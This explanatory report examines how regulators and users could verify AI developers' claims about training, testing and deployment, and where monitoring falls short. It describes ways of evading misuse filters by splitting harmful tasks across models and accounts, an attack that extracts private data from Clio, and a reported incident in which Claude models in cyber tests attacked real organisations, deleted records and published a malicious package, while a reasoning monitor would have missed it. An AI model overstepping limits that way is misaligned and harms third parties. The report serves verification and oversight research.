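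A government could discourage false promises by requiring a senior manager to sign a statement of purpose and holding the manager and the company liable if it is false. Unlike technical methods, this approach allows a court to order the company to hand over private messages and plans once there is good reason for suspicion. However, much of the harm may already have happened by the time this evidence arrives.

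The penalty would also have to be very large if exposure is unlikely. If a company expects to make $50 million from secret attacks and has a 5% chance of exposure, a fine has to exceed $1 billion for the attacks to lose money on average. Many companies couldn't pay that, so the threat of prison for the people who signed might be a stronger deterrent.

The wording of the statement matters as much as the penalty. "We have no plan to sell flaws" is hard to disprove because the company can later say that it changed its mind. "We will not sell flaws before 2029" reveals less about what the company wants, but it is much easier to disprove because a court needs only evidence of a sale.

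Liability would do little against a rival state, because no court can force a great power to hand over its secret plans. Governments would have to rely on capability limits and rules about conduct, then judge the other side's motives for themselves, as they already do when they read an inspector's report on uranium.

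## Why proofs do not reach what users do with a model

A developer with good intentions can still have customers who do harm. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write an email from a bank, warning of a problem with the reader's account and asking them to log in. The provider could use an inference proof to show which model wrote the email, and could also prove that a safety filter checked it. But once the email leaves the server, neither proof shows whether the customer deletes it, shows it to colleagues or sends it to 10,000 strangers.

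The provider may not even know who receives the reply. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) cites a case reported by Anthropic in which a reseller forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests in ten days. The reseller spread them over 5,380 accounts, so each sent only about six a day, no more than an ordinary user might.

### Hosted, self-run and published models

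A developer can see the most of what users do when it runs the model on its own servers, where it can read prompts and replies, block some of them and close accounts. Bluemke and colleagues add that the developer can withdraw the model if a dangerous ability is discovered. Even then the developer doesn't see everything, because some business customers have agreements that stop it from keeping their conversations.

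Other customers, such as a hospital or an army, may run the model on their own machines to keep their data private. Attestation could show the developer that those machines started the agreed software with its safety filter on. The prompts and replies would stay with the customer.

If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them. Bluemke and colleagues point out that the developer then cannot verify how people use the model or prevent misuse by technical means. A licence may allow it to sue, but only if it hears about the misuse. Users can also fine-tune the model until it no longer refuses harmful requests. The altered weights no longer match the developer's commitment, so proofs about the original don't apply to them, and the developer may never learn that they exist.

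### One email, two senders

Companies often send their own staff fake scam emails to see who clicks. A bank's security team might therefore ask a model for the same email a criminal would. A proof of the computation would look the same for both, so it could not reveal the user's intent, just as it cannot reveal a developer's.

The provider could ask what the email is for, but the criminal could also answer "staff training". Checking that the customer works for a bank would be better evidence, though it still wouldn't show where the email went.

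Filters that judge the text alone flag harmless requests and miss harmful ones. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) found that Anthropic's filters had wrongly flagged requests for help with job applications, security-related programming questions, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. The filters also often missed translations of sexually explicit text, even though these broke Anthropic's rules.

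### Harmful tasks in harmless parts

A user can also divide a harmful task so that no single request looks harmful. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested this with 300 tasks, each asking for a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, then a leading model, refused. Llama 2 70B, a weaker open model, usually tried but failed. Neither model alone succeeded more than about 3% of the time. When Claude did the difficult, harmless part of each task and Llama did the easy, harmful part, they succeeded 43% of the time.

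The gain was smaller for some pairs. Mistral 7B, another open model, succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Claude's help. GPT-4 judged the results, so the percentages are approximate, and all these models are now old. A verifier would still face the same difficulty, because Claude wrote only ordinary, secure code. Claude's provider could have proved every reply and run it through a perfect filter without finding anything wrong.

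Users can divide a task among accounts as well as models. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that a provider's records can look the same whether one person is collecting all the answers or several unrelated people each wanted one, in which case the provider cannot tell from the records which it is. *Magnet* (2026) tested tasks divided among separate sessions on nine models. Dividing them helped with some models and made little difference with others. *Magnet* recommends monitoring each user across sessions, which requires the provider to know which sessions belong to the same user.

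### When a simulation is real

Whether a set of commands is an exercise or a crime can depend on the network where they are run. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test gave the model a fictional scenario and asked it to retrieve a secret from another machine. The prompts said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

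Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, downloaded the company's user data and deleted records. Another model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. On an isolated network, the same commands would have harmed nobody. An inference proof could have confirmed every word of the prompts and replies, but anyone who read only the task would have thought the attack was simulated.

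Anthropic concluded that the models had received considerable evidence that the internet was real and had tended to explain it away. When researchers replayed parts of the PyPI incident with clearer signs that it was real, Mythos 5 mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Better judgement would therefore have prevented some of the harm. But a model's only information about its surroundings is the text and data it receives, so a user who wanted to attack a real company could describe it as a simulation.

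Monitors can fail in the same way. Anthropic tested one that reads a model's written reasoning, and it would have missed the PyPI incident because the reasoning led it to classify the activity as not real. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. To establish what the commands had done, investigators needed evidence from outside the conversation, such as the network's configuration and what had happened on the machines at the other end.

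### Learning about use without reading conversations

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks, partly because users change what they do. Auditors therefore need recent evidence of how people use the model, and some of it can come from summaries that hide individual conversations.

Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, produces such summaries in five steps:

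1. A model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details.
2. Software groups similar answers.
3. It discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations.
4. A model writes a title and a short description for each remaining group.
5. Another check removes descriptions that contain private information.

The analyst sees the descriptions and the size of each group. Tamkin and colleagues tested the method, called Clio, on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. It assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, no private information reached the final descriptions. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a provider could afford to do it often.

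Clio can find patterns that no single conversation reveals. It exposed a network of accounts all asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules individually, but Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts for coordinated abuse. This required giving up some privacy. Anthropic's safety team uses a version of Clio that keeps small groups of conversations, skips the final privacy check and can link results to accounts. The private version could have revealed the abuse, but not who was responsible.

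Rare misuse is a bigger problem. If one person among millions asks for help with a serious attack, the private version of Clio discards the conversation because it doesn't belong to a large enough group. Tamkin and colleagues also say that Clio cannot prove that a kind of misuse is absent, determine what users intend, or observe what they do afterwards.

Outsiders can use the tool too. In 2026, Anthropic ran studies for three research groups, each covering about 250,000 conversations (Anthropic, 2026). The researchers could not read the conversations, so they had trouble spotting errors. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of asking about each user's attitude to running. The model might classify someone who wanted book recommendations as disliking running, because reading is stationary. Similarly, a regulator who asked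 what was harmful about each conversation would get an answer even for harmless ones. The studies also left out business customers and those who connect their own software to Claude.

Clio's privacy protection is disputed. Researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published results and failed. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio by planting conversations in its input, and recovered the medical history in up to 65% of invented medical chats. The attacker already knew the target's age, gender and at least one symptom. Anthropic considers planting conversations impractical, since an attacker would not know when a study was collecting data and most planted conversations would miss the random sample. Annamalai and colleagues reply that privacy should not depend on an attack being difficult,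 and recommend methods with a mathematical guarantee. Their experiment is good evidence that Clio's privacy layers can fail together, but it doesn't show that anyone has extracted a real user's private information.

### Proving that a filter ran

A provider can offer stronger evidence about its own safeguards. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) put a public safety filter inside the same TEE as a private AI agent (a program that uses a model to carry out tasks). The attestation report covers the filter's code, the request and the reply, so a user who can't see how the agent works can still check that this filter handled this reply.

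Replies and filtering took 34% longer on average inside the TEE. Signing a report took about a tenth of a second, and checking it about five milliseconds. The researchers altered the filter, the report or the reply 210 times, and the check detected every change.

The filter was much less reliable than the proof. In tests it caught only 54% of unsafe material, and the 46% it missed would still come with a valid report that the filter had run. Because the filter's code is public, a dishonest developer could also practise getting past it. The models, including the one that did the filtering, ran on outside services. The report showed that the program had contacted those services, but the user had to trust them to run the right models.

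Each report covers one reply. To show that the filter ran on every request, the provider also needs a complete list of requests, as it does when a regulator samples inference proofs. Customers could help by having their software reject any reply without a report.

### Watermarks

A watermark can provide evidence after a model's output leaves the server. In August 2026, Anthropic began marking Claude's output worldwide after signing a code of practice under the EU's AI Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*). Images and some other files carry a signed record, while text carries a hidden pattern in the writing.

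One common way to watermark text uses a secret rule to divide the possible words in half at each position, and the model slightly favours one half. Suppose it picks from the favoured half 70% of the time. In 200 words, about 140 would come from that half, compared with about 100 in ordinary writing. Ordinary writing would reach 140 by chance less than once in 100 million texts. In 20 words, the model would pick about 14 from the favoured half, but ordinary writing would contain at least that many about 6% of the time. Short passages are therefore hard to mark, and United Nations University notes that the EU code excludes text under 200 tokens.

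Rewriting weakens the pattern. If someone replaced half of the 200 words, the expected count would fall to 120. About 3 in 1,000 unmarked texts would reach that count by chance, so it would be weak grounds for accusing anyone. Anthropic says that heavy editing, paraphrasing or translation can remove the mark. The mark can also appear on human writing that someone asked Claude to proofread or translate, a problem that Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises for press releases.

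If the bank email reached a victim with a watermark intact, investigators would have reason to think Claude had processed it, but they wouldn't know who had asked for it. The signed record on files doesn't identify the user either, according to Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude*. When a model's weights are published, users control the software that picks the words, so they can turn this kind of watermark off.

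### Incident reports

Victims and investigators can supply evidence of harm, which the server's records lack, but only for the incidents they notice. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs before reporting the first three break-ins in July 2026. In August, it found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of runs with internet access that the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

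Anthropic had complete records of its own tests and still overlooked an incident for months. A provider investigating a customer would usually have only its own records, not the customer's. Outsiders who want to check an incident report also need to see private material. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to its records and staff for at least eight weeks.

### Could closer monitoring close the gap?

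Monitoring works much better when the monitor can see a whole task. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), ten of the fourteen monitoring methods tested with one open model caught 78% to 96% of harmful tasks that users had split into parts. A provider that linked each person's accounts and kept long records could therefore catch many people who now go undetected.

Monitoring would mostly intrude on the privacy of innocent users. Suppose that 100 of a service's million users are planning harm, and that a monitor catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 10,000 innocent people, more than 100 for every offender it caught. Bluemke and colleagues suggest that privacy-preserving tools could check a model's outputs without revealing anything about a particular user. A monitor sealed inside a TEE could do this until it flagged a conversation,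 but then somebody would have to read the conversation to find out whether the flag was right.

Reliably linking accounts would probably require checking identity documents. A patient with an embarrassing illness, or an employee wondering whether to report a crime at work, might then decide not to ask a model for advice. Companies would also have to share records to catch someone who used several services. Even these measures would not have exposed the two-model method that Jones and colleagues tested, because the user could run the weaker model at home.

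Closer monitoring is therefore most useful against people who repeatedly abuse one hosted service. Sun and colleagues list other measures that could help, including making new identities harder to create and limiting what users can do with the answers. A sensible compromise would require proof of identity only for the few abilities that could do the most damage, and rely on aggregate analysis for ordinary conversations. A verified user could still use a permitted answer to hurt someone, and the provider would probably learn of it only if the victim or the police contacted it.

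## Joining the evidence: one model followed from training to service

A regulator usually needs several claims about the same model. Suppose a company has built a fictional model called Heron, with 200 billion parameters, and makes five statements about it:

- **Compute:** Training took fewer than 10^26 FLOP.
- **Data:** Training used a committed dataset and nothing else.
- **Test:** Heron scored below 50, the agreed danger level, on a test of biological knowledge.
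- **Storage:** The weights have not changed since the test.
- **Service:** The same weights now answer customers.

Each statement could be true of a different model. The company could train a small model within the limit, test a weak one and serve a strong one, and every proof would still be valid.

### One string in every record

A commitment to the weights prevents this. Suppose Heron's commitment, shortened to four characters, is 7c1e. The records then fit together like this:

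```
training:  dataset, 6 × 10^25 FLOP     → weights 7c1e
test:      weights 7c1e, questions     → score 38
storage:   weights 7c1e on every server, every day
service:   weights 7c1e, prompt        → reply
```

The verifier compares the strings. If the training record ended in 7c1e and the test record started with 9a40, both might be accurate, but they would describe different weights. The comparison is easy, but somebody still has to check which file the servers load, perhaps with attestation.

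The training record must also start from weights that an agreed random rule produced, to rule out an earlier, unrecorded run.

One set of weights may have several commitments. A TEE hashes the file as it stands, while FlashProve converts and encodes the weights first. The two commitments won't match even if the company is honest, so a training record and an inference proof can't be joined without a further step, however strong each is. A trusted machine could load the file once and calculate both commitments, or the company could prove in zero knowledge that both come from the same weights.

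### Changes after the test

Most companies keep changing a model after testing it. If the developer fine-tunes Heron, the commitment changes, and the score of 38 applies only to the old version. The developer could prove that the new weights came from the old ones through a small amount of training, but that may be enough to make a model stop refusing harmful requests, so the new version needs its own test. Weekly updates would require 52 tests a year, each with questions the developer has not seen.

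Low-rank adaptation is easier to miss because the main file still matches 7c1e while the model behaves differently, so the commitment has to include the added matrices.

A quantised copy also has a new string. The company can prove that it made the copy from the tested weights by a fixed rounding rule, but the copy still needs its own test. If the company serves a 16-bit copy on some chips and a 4-bit copy on others, it should test both.

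Neither a new system prompt (the standing instructions that a provider adds to each conversation) nor a new tool changes the weights. A search tool could raise Heron's score from 38 to 60, past the danger level, while every string stayed the same. An auditor who examines one component and treats the result as if it covered the whole system makes what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error.

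The company could avoid this by committing to everything that shapes the replies:

```
                     release
                   /         \
            weights           setup
            /     \          /     \
     main file  added    system   tools and
                matrices prompt   filters
```

If the company changes only the system prompt, the strings for the release and the setup will change, but the string for the weights will stay the same. The verifier can see which part changed without reading it, then apply an agreed rule about which changes require a new test.

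Brundage and colleagues recommend something similar for audits in general. Auditors would list the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse automatically if any of them failed. Automated monitoring would check for changes in settings, and a new release or a serious incident would trigger a new review.

Some changes would still go undetected. The commitment can fix the search tool's program but not the web pages it finds. Business customers often write their own instructions, so the auditor would have to test Heron with instructions designed to raise its score and hope that no customer wrote instructions that raised it further.

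The chain also covers only Heron, not any stronger model the company keeps for internal use. Brundage and colleagues point out that such a model can do harm without a public release, so they would audit the organisation as well as the product.

### What the records reveal

Zero-knowledge proofs hide the files, but the existence, date and size of each record can still give something away.

The dates show when the company finished training and how long it spent on testing. In the training design by Peigné and colleagues, the developer also publishes an entry for each step, so an observer could see the run slow or stop. A competitor might guess that chips had failed or that a release was close.

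The length of a Merkle proof reveals roughly how many items the tree holds. If the company opens one training file and supplies 22 hashes with it, the tree, if balanced, must hold between about 2.1 million and 4.2 million files. The same calculation on a day's replies would roughly measure how much business the company does.

A series of yes-or-no answers can also reveal an exact score. A proof that Heron scored below 50 does not reveal that it scored 38. But if the verifier could go on to ask whether the score was below 25, then below 37, and so on, seven answers would be enough to find any whole-number score from 0 to 100. The two sides should therefore fix the threshold before the test and limit further questions.

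Commitments also reveal roughly how many models there are, since twelve new strings in three months suggest about twelve versions. The company could hide this by mixing fresh random characters into each commitment, so that nobody could tell when two strings came from the same weights. But the records are joined by matching strings, so the company would then need an extra proof to join them.

Some systems reveal the architecture too, either completely, as zkLLMPoT does, or in part, as the design by Peigné and colleagues does.

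Publishing on a fixed schedule and padding the trees with blank entries would hide some of this information. A company could also keep the records from its competitors by sending them only to the regulator. If rival states were verifying each other, however, the records would go to a competitor, so the two sides would have to decide how much of this information they could tolerate revealing.

### How the errors combine

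Suppose a regulator has checked all five statements and has this much confidence in each. The percentages are illustrative.

| Statement | Evidence | What it depends on | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Replay of sampled training, plus compute accounting | A trusted machine and a complete list of chips | 90% |
| Data | Replay of the same sample | Undeclared data being common enough to turn up | 80% |
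| Test | Evaluation inside a TEE | The chip maker's signing keys | 99% |
| Storage | Attested records of what the servers loaded | The chip maker's signing keys | 99% |
| Service | Proofs for a random sample of replies | A complete list of replies | 99% |

If the possible errors are independent, the chance that all five statements are true is 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 70%. If they aren't independent, the chance could be from 67%, if no two errors occur together, to 80%, if they overlap as much as possible.

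Making the service check perfect would raise confidence in the whole chain only from 70% to 71%. Raising confidence in the data from 80% to 90% would bring it to 79%. A regulator that wants assurance about the whole chain should therefore spend any extra money on checking the dataset. A regulator that only wants to know whether customers get the tested model can ignore the training statements.

Several methods can also check the same statement. If replay misses a forbidden dataset 20% of the time and whistleblowers miss it 60% of the time, both will miss it 12% of the time, provided their failures are independent. Baker and colleagues propose six layers on this principle: security features in the chips, network taps, analogue sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. They call the layers "largely independent" and think a full version of any one could verify compliance by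 itself.

The test and storage checks in the table both rely on the chip maker's keys, so one stolen key would defeat both. Another attested report from the same chips would add little, but an employee's testimony could expose the fraud because it doesn't depend on those keys.

False alarms also add up across the chain. If each of the five checks wrongly flags an honest company 1% of the time, a monthly audit has about a 45% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year.

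### Who thinks the methods are ready?

Expert judgements about readiness are also evidence, but they are mostly expectations formed before anyone has measured how often the methods detect cheating.

Tom Milton heads Amodo, the engineering firm that has built a traffic limiter and a network tap, and has more practical experience than most. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, recommends Milton's interview of 23 October with the podcast 80,000 Hours as an introduction to the subject. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR, the seed-based test by Karvonen and colleagues, on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Milton also has a stake in the outcome, and in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* he urges the British government to back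 this kind of technology.

| Source | Method | Adversary | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | Literature review and discussions with experts | A well-resourced state | Most mechanisms need years of development, but inspections can often replace them |
| Baker and colleagues, July 2025 | Literature review and 18 expert interviews | A state determined to hide violations | Staff-based layers are closest to ready; a cheater could probably get round the technical layers until research advances |
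| *Verification for International AI Governance*, July 2025 | Analysis of five families of agreement under pessimistic assumptions | A state with secrets to protect | Rules on data-centre computing are not verifiable today, but would be after five years of serious effort |
| Brundage and colleagues, January 2026 | Review of current AI assessments and lessons from other industries | A company, which at the higher levels may be lying | The lowest of four audit levels is the best current practice; the top two are not yet feasible |
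| Amodo | Building a pilot | Rival states | Robustness and precision will improve step by step |

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from assuming different adversaries. Harack, discussing commercial models, wrote in April 2026 that the kind of private evaluation OpenMined tried with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute could be applied at scale today. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips were secure enough for the same task, but they were considering a hostile state.

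They also assume different amounts of access. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will, so inspectors can enter buildings when the technology falls short. *Verification for International AI Governance* assumes that intelligence agencies and armed forces will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover even that work without exposing it, which makes inspectors much less useful. This difference helps explain why Scher and Thiergart think states could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to do so very soon, while *Verification for International AI Governance* gives a "no" for data-centre rules.

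The deadline also depends on what a treaty would do. David, who is not an expert and used AI heavily for the research, argues that a pause in training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would let the data centres reopen. On that view, a pause could start before the tools were ready but would be much more expensive.

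Proposals also differ on how much cheating a verifier can tolerate, so a method could be ready by one standard and years away by another. Baker and colleagues concentrate on large-scale work, so a violation on 200 chips falls outside their goal. Scher and Thiergart worry that sites with about 5,000 chips could be used together. Under Cankaya's draft, evasion too small to matter would be acceptable, provided the system is very likely to catch anything larger. Brundage and colleagues want their highest audit level to rule out any deception large enough to affect the conclusions.

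The author lists of these five works overlap. Miles Brundage helped write three, and Aaron Scher and Ben Harack each helped write two. The works' agreement that technical methods cannot yet verify a rival's training is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, although nobody has demonstrated a working system that would contradict it. The 36-month estimate by Peigné and colleagues covers only a proof of concept for training proofs.

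The judgements also become outdated quickly. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions of private evaluation to be available soon, and Pour Demain's trial has since proved them right. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes recomputing samples for now and switching to zero-knowledge proofs if they become practical. For short replies, that switch now looks much closer than it did when the four earlier works appeared, all before FlashProve.

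### What rules rely on today

Current rules use very little of this. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model meets the 10^25 FLOP threshold or the provider learns that it will. The provider calculates the compute itself, so Heron's developer would supply its own figure to the regulator. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model, but the Act does not require a training proof, a replay or power-meter readings.

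Evidence about tests is often no better. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products, from which outsiders can rarely learn the exact test conditions or whether the company left out bad results. Companies that give outsiders more access usually do so under individual contracts and can influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication.

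Regulators could probably verify the service statement soonest, at least for a company that rents its chips. The auditor would record the release commitment during the test, and attestation would show that the servers had loaded the same release. Scher and Thiergart similarly suggest using a TEE to confirm that the code and weights in use match those in the evaluation. Recomputing a random sample of replies would be a separate check, and FlashProve could in principle add proofs for short replies if the company served an integer version of the model.

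Training evidence will take longer. In the online discussion of Cankaya's draft, one commenter recommends starting with inference and auditing finished models until training verification is ready. That would leave Heron's compute and data statements unproven for now, but regulators could still ask the company to submit commitments to the dataset, checkpoints and final weights along with its compute figure. Each commitment would be a string of a few dozen characters. If Heron kept the files, an auditor could later check them against the commitments using methods that are too expensive today or don't exist yet.
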